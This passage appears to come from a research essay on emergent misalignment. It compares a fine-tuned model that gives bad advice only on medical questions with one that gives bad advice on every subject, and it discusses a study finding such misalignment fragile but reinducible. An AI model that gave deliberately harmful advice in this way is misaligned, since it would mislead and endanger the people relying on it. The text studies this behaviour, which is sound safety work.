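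One possible reason for the general solution's lower loss is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow model might give it 0.9 for 95% of questions but only 0.001 for the 5% that it fails to recognise as medical, for an average loss of about 0.45. This is only a conjecture, and a chat model should usually be good at recognising medical questions.

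The comparison fits the old argument that flat solutions are simple, since "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice only about medicine". The general solution also generalises better in the technical sense, because it has learned the bad medical behaviour more efficiently. But it is more harmful, because it misbehaves on every subject, and choosing the model that tolerates more noise would select it. The test measures how well a behaviour survives random changes to the weights, whether or not the behaviour is good.

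The general solution tolerates noise, but it may not survive further training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment to be more fragile than earlier studies had implied. At first, a few examples of good behaviour seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Even after correcting for length, the researchers could make a model misaligned, realign it and make it misaligned again.
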